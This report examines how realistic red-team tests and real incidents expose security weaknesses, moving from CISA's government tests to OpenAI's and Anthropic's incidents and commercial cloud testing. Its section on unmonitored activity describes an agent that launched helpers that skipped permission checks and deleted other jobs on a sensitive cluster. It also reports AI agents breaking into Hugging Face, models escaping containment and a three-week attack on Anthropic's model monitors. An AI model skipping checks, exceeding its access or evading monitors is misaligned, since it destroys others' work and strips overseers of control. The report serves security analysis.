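At the water utility, three employees clicked on a malicious link, and the defenders isolated their machines after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. Further attempts also failed. The utility's contacts then gave the team access to a machine so the test could continue. From there, the team took over the domain and gained access to every employee's cloud email. It also reached a gateway to the network that controls the utility's equipment, where the defenders caught it again.

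Starks reported that the water sector passed, while Paganini counted both organisations as fully compromised. The reports differ because the utility was good at noticing intruders but had weak internal defences against one who already had a foothold. An attacker who avoided the early alerts might have got just as far.

WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), a summary from the water sector's information-sharing body, attributed the utility's speed to defenders who knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act. WaterISAC said a bigger budget was not the reason, but it gave no budget figures and has an interest in encouraging its members. CISA's account of the government body does support the explanation about knowledge and authority, since analysts there had neither. This is good news for AI labs, because both are within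 a company's control.

CISA's current capacity to run such tests is less clear. In 2025, news outlets reported that contractors, including red-team members, had left. According to Starks, CISA replied that it had not "laid off" its red team. Starks also noted that public reports on CISA's tests have been rare since the first in 2023. Two simultaneous tests suggest that CISA had a working team when it ran them, but the new report is weak evidence about its staffing today because CISA can take months to publish, as it did with the agency it tested in 2023.

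### Which findings recur across owners

All five organisations had internal accounts with too much access. At the multi-site operator these were ordinary users' accounts, and at the agency they were old service accounts. At the government body tested in 2026, a faulty setting let a user with few privileges obtain an administrator's credentials. This is probably because broad access saves time, and often nobody is responsible for removing it when it is no longer needed. An AI lab that wants its researchers to move quickly has the same incentive to grant broad access.

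Passwords and keys in readable files are just as common. The red teams found them in scripts, in home folders, in a departed employee's notes and, at the water utility, on a server that distributes software. At the government body, the team found cloud credentials with no expiry date. Such files accumulate wherever people write code or automate routine work, and most of an AI lab's work is of this kind.

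In several of the tests, the team also used the organisation's own administrative software against it. IT departments use such software to install programs and change settings on thousands of machines, so whoever controls it can often control the machines too. CISA found that the multi-site operator did not monitor this software closely enough. A lab needs similar software to manage its laptops and servers.

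Defenders at four of the five organisations, all but the water utility, were slow to notice the intrusion. Unread or dismissed alerts were part of the reason at the agency, the government body and the operator with the accepted flaw. At the multi-site operator, the intrusion more often triggered no alert at all. More sensors would help that operator, but they could make matters worse for a team that already has thousands of false alarms.

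The evidence is weaker for a general finding that organisations relied on a single security product. CISA directly criticised only the operator with the accepted flaw for this, even though that operator had two EDR products on its workstations. The agency had a related problem, since its detection rules were written for known tools. The government body had several products in separate centres and still missed everything. All of these organisations trusted their security products to recognise an attack and did not compare network activity with that of a normal day.

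### Old equipment and federal bureaucracy

Some of the routes depended on old technology. Both operators in the earlier reports ran a 2012 version of Windows Server whose default settings let any user see who had administrator rights. The operator with the accepted flaw had also weakened the protection of its shared storage so that a few old systems could keep using it, which made it easier for the team to read everyone's files. AI labs are mostly young companies and probably have fewer such machines, but they could still relax a setting to keep one incompatible system running, even a new one.

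Divided responsibility is the clearest difference between government and the private operators. CISA blamed it for problems at the federal agency and again, in 2026, at the government body, but it was not among the main causes at the operators. It is more likely in federal agencies because they have parent departments and separately run offices. A fast-growing company can also end up with research, infrastructure and security teams that don't know what the others are monitoring.

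At the operator with the known flaw, the experts had identified the danger, and their managers had decided to accept it. That decision did not depend on federal rules, so an executive at an AI lab choosing between fixing an old server and releasing a model on time could make the same one.

### Reasoning from a handful of cases

A failure at one federal agency can have many causes, such as federal pay, purchasing rules, old machines or one careless team. If the same failure also occurs at an operator outside the federal government, federal pay and purchasing rules can't be necessary for it. The remaining causes, such as convenience and too many alerts, are more likely to exist at an AI lab too. A finding that recurs inside and outside the federal government is therefore more likely to apply to labs than one from a single test, however severe.

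The recurrence may have two other explanations. CISA ran all the tests, and a red team that has succeeded with a method will probably look for the same opening next time. All five organisations also ran Windows domains, so some of the similarity comes from one supplier's product. A lab that manages its accounts differently would be safe from some of these routes, but it might still give accounts too much power.

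The way these tests were selected and reported could bias the results in either direction, so they don't establish a failure rate. The operators volunteered, perhaps because they took security seriously or because they suspected a problem. CISA chose the agency, wrote the three earlier reports in coordination with the organisations concerned, and may prefer to publish tests that offer a clear lesson.

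Three cases would be too few to estimate how many organisations would fail to notice such a red team on their own, even if CISA had picked them at random. If the true share were only 37%, three random picks would still all fail about one time in twenty, since 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is roughly 0.05. Three failures out of three are therefore compatible with a problem that affects anything from a minority of organisations to nearly all of them.

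CISA has written more generally that gaining access to the central directory is not unusual in most of its red-team tests, and that it rarely finds defenders who can secure and monitor the directory quickly and effectively. CISA gave no figures, but its remark suggests that the published cases are not unusual among the organisations it tests.

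## What incidents, bug reports and outside reviews show about AI labs' own security

CISA's teams attacked working networks and recorded what the defenders did, so their reports can give timelines and causes. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of a whole AI lab. The direct evidence on labs comes from incidents that became public, flaws reported by outside researchers, reviews by outside experts and the companies' own statements about their security. This evidence is patchy, and nearly all of it concerns OpenAI and Anthropic.

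### Tests the labs pay for

Labs do pay people to attack their systems. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) announced a partnership with SpecterOps, a security firm that runs continuous simulated attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems. It gave no results from these attacks. In November 2026 OpenAI said it was planning another internal "security sprint", in which researchers from a firm called Cathedral would work with OpenAI staff and use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses.

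These arrangements share some of the better features of the military programme. The continuous attacks resemble the persistent operations against commands, and the sprint sounds much like purple teaming. But DOT&E has to report to Congress, while OpenAI decides whether outsiders learn anything. The partnership with SpecterOps is evidence that OpenAI will pay for realistic testing, but it is unknown how far the testers got or whether anyone noticed them. Regular testing does not guarantee detection, since the multi-site operator that missed almost everything CISA's team did had also tested itself regularly.

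Government testers have red-teamed ChatGPT Agent, according to OpenAI, but that was a test of a product and not of the company's network.

The closest thing to a published adversarial test concerns one internal system at Anthropic, the automated monitors that check what its AI models do inside the company. Anthropic described them in a risk report in August 2026. According to a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a staff member of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has since patched some of them. Many of the weapon tests that GAO reviewed lasted about as long. The result shows little about how well Anthropic would resist hackers, since the monitors watch for misbehaving models and not for human intruders. Still, as in the government tests, a skilled outsider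 with some time found holes that the owner had missed.

### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work, and stole details about the design of the company's technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reported that the hacker apparently did not get training data, algorithms or customer data. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but not the public, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to be an individual without government ties. The New York Times broke the story in July 2024 (Fortune, 2024).

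An incident like this proves that a weakness existed but little else, because the public accounts leave out how the hacker got in and how long the access lasted. Without knowing the cause, we can't tell whether the hacker exploited the same weakness as CISA's teams.

The breach is still informative because the hacker reached a staff forum. Such a forum gathers conversations that can reveal a lab's training methods, and it has to be open to many people to be useful. CISA's teams found something similar in the shared folders of the organisations they tested.

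OpenAI's reason for staying quiet is only partly reassuring. If the hacker was a lone individual, the theft did less damage to national security than theft by a foreign government would have, but the forum's defences also failed against someone with far fewer resources than a state.

States have also shown an interest in AI labs. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes a group, probably based in China, that sent OpenAI's employees tailored phishing emails while using the company's models to support its hacking. The attempt is evidence about the attackers but does not show how well OpenAI's defences work. Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026) reports that by late 2026 the labs were recruiting from US intelligence agencies to counter state espionage. Such recruits may ease the shortage of people who know how advanced attackers work, which has held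 back the Pentagon's red teams.

### Contractors inside Anthropic's systems

In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that contractors were using its models without permission. The contractors worked for data-labelling vendors, which write and grade examples for training AI. A few of them had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They used the key to reach models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable.

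The route was open for several weeks, and the contractors could reach Mythos Preview through it for about two of them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not get model weights or customer data, or enter the company's core networks. Without the weights, they could use Mythos Preview only until Anthropic cut them off.

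Government tests have found similar weaknesses. One key gave access to more models than the contractors' work required, and all five organisations in CISA's reports likewise had accounts with too much access. The contractors also resembled the Pentagon's "near-siders", who can reach a system without being authorised to use it. The contractors got in through a supplier's environment, which a test of Anthropic's own offices and servers could easily have left out. The rules of at least one of the weapon tests excluded a contractor's network in this way.

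Anthropic reported a second failure involving the same vendors. From May 2025 until April 2026, all of their traffic ran without the filters that block requests about biological weapons. In that time, about 50,000 people, vetted only by the vendors, exchanged some 133 million messages with the models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have flagged. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had. The search flagged 62 transcripts, not counting authorised red-teaming, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

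This was a safety control that stopped working, not a break-in, but it seems to have a cause that both military and civilian testers have found. Nobody checked that the control was working, just as nobody checked the filter that one infrastructure operator had set only to record attacks.

### Activity that nobody was watching

In another incident in the August report, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start helper agents that skipped the usual permission checks. One helper deleted many other jobs on the cluster, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. The company's monitoring covered neither this employee's use of AI nor the helpers.

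Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agent from skipping the checks. Its monitoring still does not cover all employees or all activity on sensitive clusters.

The instructions that caused this incident were already out of date, although the company was founded only in 2021. Forgotten settings trouble old government networks, but young companies can have them too, because software teams that change their tools every few months can quickly leave obsolete settings behind.

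Anthropic's monitoring involves a trade-off that also appears in CISA's reports. One monitor checks all traffic from certain common tools, but another checks only 0.2% of a broad category of internal requests. Further filtering leaves about 50 cases a week for people to review. Reviewers avoid the thousands of false alarms that hid CISA's team at the government body it tested in 2026, but most traffic of some kinds goes unchecked. These figures cover only the monitoring of AI models, and Anthropic has published less about how it watches for human intruders.

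This evidence comes from Anthropic, which chose what to disclose. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had expected mistakes at least this bad but had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all. He took the report as moderately good news, assuming the company had not left out the worst, which is hard for outsiders to check. Still, a company has little reason to invent embarrassing failures, so the ones it admits are probably real.

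### How Hacktron got into OpenAI

On 25 July 2026 three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI. They had set out to look for flaws at companies that develop frontier models. The fullest account is by Bradbury (2026), in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*. It describes three steps:

1. The researchers found a flaw in the way a popular forum program, Discourse, handles uploaded images. OpenAI uses Discourse for its public support forum, and the flaw let them take control of that server. Dozens of other major online services had the same flaw.
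2. A second flaw, in OpenAI's single sign-on system, gave them access to the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged in to the forum. Some of those people were OpenAI employees. (Single sign-on lets a person use one account for several services, and Codex is OpenAI's coding tool.)
3. One employee's Codex account had a connection to the place where OpenAI stores its software on GitHub. Through it the researchers reached an internal code repository.

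They reached the repository less than 72 hours after they began investigating the image flaw. To prove they had access, they used the employee's Codex account to propose a harmless change to the code. They avoided looking at sensitive information.

Reports differ on how many employees were affected. Bradbury mentions one, while Hacktron's own post, quoted in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026), refers to "multiple OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts". The Hacker News (2026) also reported several. The most likely explanation is that the researchers took over several accounts, one of which led to the repository.

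The researchers used Claude, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 found the image flaw but could not turn it into an attack that worked reliably on a standard installation. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, the team had a working attack overnight. The case suggests that a small team can now attempt work that would once have needed a larger one, but the researchers were specialists who knew where to look, so it doesn't show that a novice could have done the same.

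Hacktron reached the repository before it told OpenAI about the flaws, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). In that respect, the break-in was more like an unannounced red-team test than the work OpenAI commissions. But it was a poor test of detection because the researchers stopped early and reported themselves. It isn't clear whether OpenAI's defenders had noticed anything by then.

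Anyone who had read the government reports would easily recognise the route. It began with a flaw in a widely used product, on a server that was not very valuable in itself. It continued through links between systems, each with an ordinary purpose, much like the connections DOT&E warned about in fiscal 2025. The last step used the organisation's own tool against it, as CISA's teams did with software for managing laptops and servers.

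Nothing in the accounts of the break-in suggests that Hacktron reached model weights. The researchers stopped at the repository, so nobody outside OpenAI knows whether a thief could have gone from there to the weights. The repository itself could have been valuable. Source code can reveal a lab's training methods, and it may also contain passwords and keys, which CISA's teams repeatedly found in scripts. An attacker might also have tried to add malicious code, although someone normally has to approve a change before it takes effect.

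OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after Hacktron's first report, paid the researchers $6,500, and hired the firm in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) reported that Hacktron would check whether OpenAI's systems are secure when they interact with outside services, an area close to the weakness Hacktron had exploited.

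### What bug bounties reward

OpenAI's payment came from its bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. The company sets the rules, which determine what researchers look for. It also runs a second programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for problems that could cause harm but do not count as security vulnerabilities.

Bug bounties usually exclude phishing employees, bribing them or entering offices. Red teams rely on phishing and sometimes enter offices, and RAND warned about bribery. Bounties therefore produce a lot of evidence about flaws in software anyone can reach over the internet, but little about how staff respond to a patient attacker.

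Many of the flaws that outsiders find are also product flaws. In *Pwning OpenAI Atlas*, Pedhapati and sudi described a bug in OpenAI's web browser that let them control a user's tabs and capture the codes that keep people logged in to other sites. In 2024 an engineer pointed out that the ChatGPT app for Mac stored conversations without encryption, which OpenAI then corrected. Both flaws put users at risk, but they reveal little about the defences around OpenAI's model weights, except by suggesting that the company sometimes releases software before checking it thoroughly.

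The bounty amounts are also hard to interpret. OpenAI raised its top payment from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, and to $172,000 with bonuses in November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Larger payments should attract more skilled researchers, which may increase the number of reports even if the software is improving. The $6,500 for Hacktron was a payment for a single flaw under the programme's rules, not an estimate of what access to an internal repository would be worth to a thief.

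### How the labs found out

For comparison with the government tests, the most useful details are how each lab learned of a problem and what it did next.

| Event | How the lab learned of it | How long it had lasted | What the lab did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into OpenAI's staff forum, 2023 | Unclear | Unclear | Told staff and board, but not the public |
| Contractors' use of Anthropic's models, 2026 | Tip from outside | Several weeks | Contained it within 90 minutes |
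| Missing biological filters at Anthropic, 2025–2026 | Unclear | Eleven months | Searched the transcripts it still had |
| AI agent deleting jobs at Anthropic | The jobs disappeared | Unclear | Added controls on permissions |
| Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI, 2026 | Hacktron's report | Unclear | Fixed its own flaw in about 14 hours |

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an online repository for models and datasets, and OpenAI did not find out until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

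No public account credits a lab's own monitoring with discovering any of these events. CISA found much the same at the federal agency and at the operator with the accepted flaw. The similarity is real but weaker than it looks, because an intrusion that a lab's monitors catch in the first hour will probably never become news. The list therefore shows that detection can fail at labs, but not how often it does.

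Repair speed is the clearest sign in the direct evidence that labs may do better than government bodies at something. OpenAI fixed its login flaw in about 14 hours, while the federal agency took more than two weeks to patch a web server after CISA's team reported the flaw. Anthropic's 90-minute response was faster still. The difference is partly because a lab controls its own login system and can cancel a key at once, whereas some weapon programmes had to wait for a contractor. Companies also have a reason to publicise their quick repairs and not their slow ones.

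### The December 2026 reviews

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale. Reuters could not independently verify the report (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

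Other accounts of the same story differ slightly. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) also places both companies "at or just below" SL3, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) places them below it. Both ratings are below SL4, the minimum needed to stop leading state groups.

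Two former US officials supported the finding. Brianna Rosen, formerly of the National Security Council, has studied both companies' practices and said that neither is "even fully" at SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the labs' spending on security did not match their warnings about AI and that they should have to do more.

Anthropic disputed the way the assessments had been described. It said RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems.

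The objection has some force, because reviewers without such access have to rely on sources like published policies and interviews, and a company may have good reasons to keep its best defences out of both. But the missing access could just as easily have hidden weaknesses. The old passwords and unread alerts that CISA's teams found would not have appeared in a policy document. If anything, an outside review is more likely to miss everyday failures than to exaggerate them.

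The deeper limitation is that such a review covers only the design of a lab's security. Reviewers can find that a lab lacks a measure SL4 requires, but even with full access to documents, they would need a test or a real attack to learn whether the staff would notice an intruder on a Sunday night.

Earlier reviews reached similar conclusions. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises federal agencies, had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs, and had found some labs' protection against espionage very poor. *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates frontier companies' security as broadly equivalent to SL3. Their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of reviews suggests, because the reviewers may have talked to some of the same people and most use RAND's scale.

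### What Anthropic concedes

Anthropic's August report does much to settle the argument about states. In it, Anthropic says its protections are meant to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together flaws that nobody else knows about yet. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher standard of stopping those attackers too.

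The security Anthropic describes comes close to the definition of SL3, but may fall short of it against insiders. That is consistent with "at or just below", even though Anthropic objects to how RAND reached that conclusion. This admission deserves more weight than the same statement from a critic, because it is against the company's interest. Anthropic's remark about the other labs deserves less weight, because it has no inside view of them and benefits from the comparison.

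The report also names ten controls that protect the weights, which ai.rud.is lists. Seven of them correspond closely to failures in the government tests:

| Control at Anthropic | Related failure in government tests |
|---|---|
| Physical security keys for logging in | Guessed or stolen passwords were enough to log in |
| Hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts | Cloud credentials never expired, and some passwords were over eight years old |
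| Machines run only approved programs | Employees ran malicious files from phishing emails |
| Two people must approve access to weights | One powerful account opened sensitive servers |
| Division of the network into segments | Red teams moved around easily once inside |
| Limits on outgoing bandwidth | A red team split up its data and sent it out in pieces |
| Central monitoring for unusual behaviour | Defenders looked for known tools and missed unusual traffic |

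The other three restrict which devices can connect, where cloud data can be stored and which network locations can issue powerful commands.

If they work as described, these controls would have stopped or slowed much of what CISA's teams did, and some, such as the limits on outgoing bandwidth, go beyond anything the organisations they tested had. The government's findings about basic weaknesses may therefore apply less to the part of Anthropic's network that holds the weights than to the rest of the company.

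There are reasons for caution. The public version of the report omits caveats on six of the ten controls and does not identify the six. Officials at one defence agency offered GAO a list of controls instead of test results. Anthropic listed the missing biological filters as a control for eleven months while they provided no protection.

The incidents do not help resolve this. The forum, the contractors' API key and the code repository all lay outside the innermost defences, so they are evidence about the systems around the weights. The reviews and the list of controls concern the weights themselves, but nobody outside the company has seen how those controls perform under attack. The public evidence is therefore consistent both with a well-protected core inside an ordinary corporate network and with a core that has the same weaknesses as the rest.

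Anthropic expects defending itself to get harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and it thinks attackers are gaining from better AI models faster than defences are improving.

### Silence from the other labs

Far less is public about Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers. In July 2026 KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases in which their AI systems got out of the environments meant to contain them. It cautioned that other developers may have had similar incidents without disclosing them, because no rule in force required them to.

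The same caution applies to break-ins, at least when the intruder takes no personal data. OpenAI gave that reason for not disclosing the 2023 intrusion publicly, and the press first reported it about fifteen months after the company told its staff. A lab with no known incidents in 2026 may have had none, may have missed them, or may not have disclosed them yet.

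## Testing systems that run in someone else's cloud

On rented machines, some of the controls that protect Anthropic's model weights, such as hourly re-authentication for cloud accounts, run partly on the cloud provider's software. Anthropic can test whether its own settings work, but it can't easily test whether someone inside the provider could get around them. The Pentagon has the same problem, and its test office has reported on it since at least fiscal 2020.

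### What a customer can test

Cloud providers split security work with their customers, an arrangement known as shared responsibility. The provider protects the buildings, the hardware and the software that divides each machine among several customers, while the customer protects what it puts there, such as its accounts, programs and data. The split depends on the service. A customer that rents plain servers has to patch the servers' operating systems itself, but a customer of a hosted email service manages little more than its users and settings.

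A red team working for the customer can normally attack only the customer's share:

| Part of the system | Who controls it | Can the customer's red team attack it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts, access rights and storage settings | Customer | Yes |
| The customer's own software and data | Customer | Yes, if the test doesn't disrupt the service |
| The service that checks logins | Provider | Only the customer's settings |
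| Software that divides machines among customers | Provider | Rarely |
| The provider's staff and management software | Provider | No |
| Data-centre buildings and hardware | Provider | No |

In early 2023 a server in Microsoft's Azure government cloud exposed internal military emails because a misconfiguration had left it without a password, according to GovCIO Media's *Companies Awarded JWCC Contract are ‘Receptive’ to Red Teaming Their Side*. A customer's red team could find that kind of mistake by scanning the customer's own machines, but it couldn't find a similar mistake in the tools the provider's engineers use to run the whole cloud.

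### The Pentagon's long wait for access

In fiscal 2020, DOT&E called for testing the commercial cloud behind the Pentagon's new office software with realistic attacks. MeriTalk quoted DOT&E as saying the tests should include the infrastructure hosting that cloud, which would require appropriate agreements with the owners. In fiscal 2021, DOT&E reported that the Pentagon's contracts did not let it independently assess vendor-owned cloud infrastructure, even though the Pentagon was storing highly sensitive classified data there. DOT&E repeated the complaint a year later.

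In fiscal 2022, DOT&E nevertheless listed commercial cloud assessments among its special projects. It was also planning joint events with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, so that each side's defenders could learn how the other detects attacks. But it still lacked the right to attack the provider's systems independently.

In December 2022, the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to compete for orders under the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a $9 billion set of contracts. Section 1553 of the defence authorisation law for fiscal 2023, which Congress passed the same month, required the Pentagon to adopt a policy and a plan for testing the security of commercial clouds that hold its classified data. The central requirement, quoted in GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2023 National Defense Authorization Act*, is that future contracts for such clouds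 must permit "independent, threat-realistic assessments" of the provider's infrastructure.

Alex Rossino, an analyst at the research firm Deltek, expected slow progress. In Nextgov/FCW's *NDAA’s cloud cyber-testing provision marks another hefty DOD compliance lift, analyst says* (2023), he said the Pentagon would have to review dozens or even hundreds of existing contracts. It also had to decide whether an internal office or an outside contractor would do the testing.

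The providers did not openly resist. Dave McKeown, then a senior Pentagon technology official, told a conference in 2023 that they were "receptive" to red-teaming of their side. He had taken the armed services' chief information officers to all four companies to ask about their designs, and he said he didn't want to "scare them off". GovCIO Media also reported that the National Security Agency was attacking the four providers' zero-trust systems, an experiment the contracts did not require. *DOD's Randy Resnick on Zero Trust Experiment with Joint Warfighter Cloud Capability* (Edwards, 2024) described the targets as systems running on the four clouds, so attacking them would not necessarily test the providers' underlying infrastructure.

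In fiscal 2023 DOT&E completed two assessments of one provider's zero-trust environment. But it reported that limited access to proprietary infrastructure had still prevented independent assessment of commercial clouds, although the new contracts and the new law both required it. *DOD’s Annual Weapon Test Report Details Findings on Digital Modernization Efforts* (Edwards, 2024) quoted a similar statement from DOT&E that the Pentagon was not doing the realistic testing "on the commercial side of cloud environments" that DOT&E's 2018 procedures called for.

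### Whether the tests have happened

Two chapters of DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* seem to conflict on whether the Pentagon realistically assessed the security of commercial clouds in fiscal 2024. According to the chapter on the Cyber Assessment Program, the Pentagon kept putting more critical data in these clouds without its own realistic assessments of their security, although the law requires them. Yet *Digital Modernization Strategy (DMS)* describes one such assessment. Between April and June 2024, the Joint Interoperability Test Command, a Pentagon test organisation, tested the cloud infrastructure of DoD365-Sec, a version of Microsoft's office software for the Pentagon's secret network. DOT&E called this the first operational cyber assessment of a secure commercial cloud under Section 1553.

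Both accounts can be true if the first was about routine tests that include the parts of a cloud the provider's staff operate. DOT&E recommended such tests that year, and it still asked for comprehensive testing of secure clouds after the DoD365-Sec assessment. DOT&E's *Executive Summary* marks the Section 1553 item as complete, but that item was only the "Plan for commercial cloud test and evaluation". In DOT&E's *Director's Introduction*, the acting director still listed testing in commercial clouds among the office's challenges.

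DOT&E also said that adequate access would involve providers sharing detailed technical data about their security technology, staff and processes, and supporting independent attacks on their side of the cloud. The Pentagon's testers and defenders would work regularly with their counterparts at the providers. A contract clause can give the Pentagon the right to all this, but carrying it out depends on the providers' cooperation.

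The same command ran one more test in August 2025, on a DoD365 service for sensitive but unclassified data. Section 1553 covers only classified data, so this test fell outside it. DOT&E could not observe the test because it was short of staff, a few months after Hegseth's cuts. It had issued a classified report on the earlier DoD365-Sec test in December 2024. DOT&E's recommendations for fiscal 2025 no longer include testing secure clouds under Section 1553, and it gave no reason for the change. It did warn that greater reliance on the cloud had concentrated cyber risks from several missions on shared infrastructure.

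The testing that Congress asked for has therefore begun, but no public evidence shows that it has become routine or that a Pentagon red team has attacked a provider's staff, login systems or management software. The classified report may contain more.

The new law removed much of the legal obstacle, so the remaining delay probably has practical causes. A red team that attacks shared infrastructure might disrupt other customers or see their data, and providers have trade secrets to protect. The Pentagon's shortage of skilled testers has probably added to the delay.

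### The signing key that opened other people's mailboxes

In May 2023 the Chinese hacking group Storm-0558 got into mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The victims included senior US and British officials (Uren, 2024). The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that reviewed major incidents for the US government, published its account in 2024.

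When someone logs in to an online service, the service issues a token, a digital pass that accompanies each later request. Microsoft signs its tokens with secret keys so that its servers can recognise genuine ones. The Board found that Storm-0558 had obtained a key Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, which let the group forge tokens. Because of a flaw in Microsoft's checks, Exchange Online also accepted these tokens for organisations' accounts. The group did not need anyone's password, and a physical security key would not have stopped it.

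The intrusion affected 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The old key still worked because Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after a replacement caused an outage, and had no automatic system to replace them. CISA's teams found similar neglect in old service-account passwords, but at Microsoft one neglected key exposed many organisations at once.

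State Department analysts, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. They noticed it in June through an alert they had written for a type of log that Microsoft charged extra for at the time. Microsoft could not determine how the group had obtained the key. Schneier (2024), in *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*, quotes the Board's conclusion that the intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture required an overhaul.

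No customer could have found the old key by testing its own accounts. Access to test Microsoft's side might have helped, but it would have been no guarantee, since Microsoft could test whatever it liked and the key still remained in use. The State Department's alert suggests that customers can partly make up for this lack of access by watching for the effects of a provider's failure, as long as the provider gives them detailed logs.

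The case is also a limited guide to what could happen to an AI lab. Storm-0558 stole emails, and the Board did not report that the group had copied large files from customers' storage. A forged login to the account that controls a lab's storage would be far more serious, but whether it would expose the weights depends on what other approvals the lab requires and what encryption it uses.

### Whose machines run the models

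Announcements of cloud deals describe computing capacity and rarely mention model weights, but any machine that trains or runs a model needs them. OpenAI relied mainly on Microsoft's cloud for years. In 2025 it added or announced capacity from Oracle, Google, Amazon and CoreWeave, a firm that rents out AI chips. Anthropic uses chips in Amazon's and Google's clouds, and by the end of 2025 it was also selling its models through Microsoft's cloud. It had also announced new data centres with Fluidstack, another chip-rental firm.

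Each additional provider that holds a copy of a model's weights is another organisation whose failure could expose them. Suppose, for illustration, that four providers each had an independent 2% chance per year of a breach that let a thief copy the weights. The chance of at least one such breach in a year would be 1 − 0.98⁴, or nearly 8%. A lab can reduce this risk by keeping its best models with fewer providers, but it may then have less computing power.

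Little is public about how the specialist firms' security compares with that of the largest clouds. The specialists are younger and have had less time to build large security teams, but they also run fewer kinds of service that an attacker could exploit. Anthropic has not said which of its providers are weaker.

### What providers allow

The large providers publish rules for customers who want to run tests. Amazon lets customers attack their own resources on listed services without asking first, but bans tests that could overwhelm a service. Google doesn't ask for notice either, provided the tests affect only the customer's own projects. Microsoft forbids customers to phish its employees or deliberately access other customers' data. It allows attempts to break out of some shared services, but anyone who succeeds must stop and report it immediately.

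These rules are reasonable because they protect other customers, but they also exclude much of what made CISA's tests informative, such as phishing staff and moving from machine to machine. A lab's red team can use these methods inside the lab's own network but can't continue into the provider's.

A lab is a very large customer and may have negotiated broader rights, but its contracts are not public. In late 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services and announced a $38 billion deal with Amazon, while the Pentagon's cloud contracts were worth $9 billion across four companies. But AI chips were scarce, and a lab competing for them may not want to delay a deal by arguing over test rights. A lab also has no equivalent of Section 1553 to support its request, and it needs the consent of the provider, a private company.

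Most customers rely instead on audits, in which an outside auditor checks the provider's controls against a standard and customers can read the result. Microsoft had passed such audits before 2023, yet it was still accepting tokens signed with a key from 2016. Such an audit is useful evidence that a provider has a process, but weaker evidence that the process would stop a capable attacker.

Google DeepMind trains its Gemini models in its parent company's data centres, largely on chips Google designed. Google's red team can therefore, in principle, attack everything from a researcher's laptop to the software that manages the cloud without asking another company. Outsiders can't tell how often it does so or what it finds. Google also rents that cloud to others, including Anthropic, so it has to keep its tenants away from its own models. Meta and xAI also run their own large data centres, which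 should give them similar freedom to test there.

### Reasons to trust a provider anyway

A defence that the customer can't test may still be better than one the customer could build itself. McKeown made this point about the Pentagon, admitting that it had not historically done a great job securing systems it built itself. The red-team results from military commands support him. A large cloud provider sees attacks on many thousands of customers and employs far more security staff than a lab could. A lab that moved everything into its own data centres could test all of it, but might also be easier to break into.

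Providers can also publish their own evidence. Amazon says it designed Nitro, the system that runs its newer servers, so that its own operators cannot log in and read customers' data. In 2023 the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gap that would contradict this claim. The review is better evidence than Amazon's word alone, but a design review can miss mistakes in how the provider builds and operates the system.

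Size alone doesn't make a cloud provider secure. Microsoft was one of the largest in the world when Storm-0558 got in, and the Board found that it lacked protections for its keys that other providers had. A lab choosing a provider therefore needs to know which particular protections it has, but limited access makes that information hard to get.

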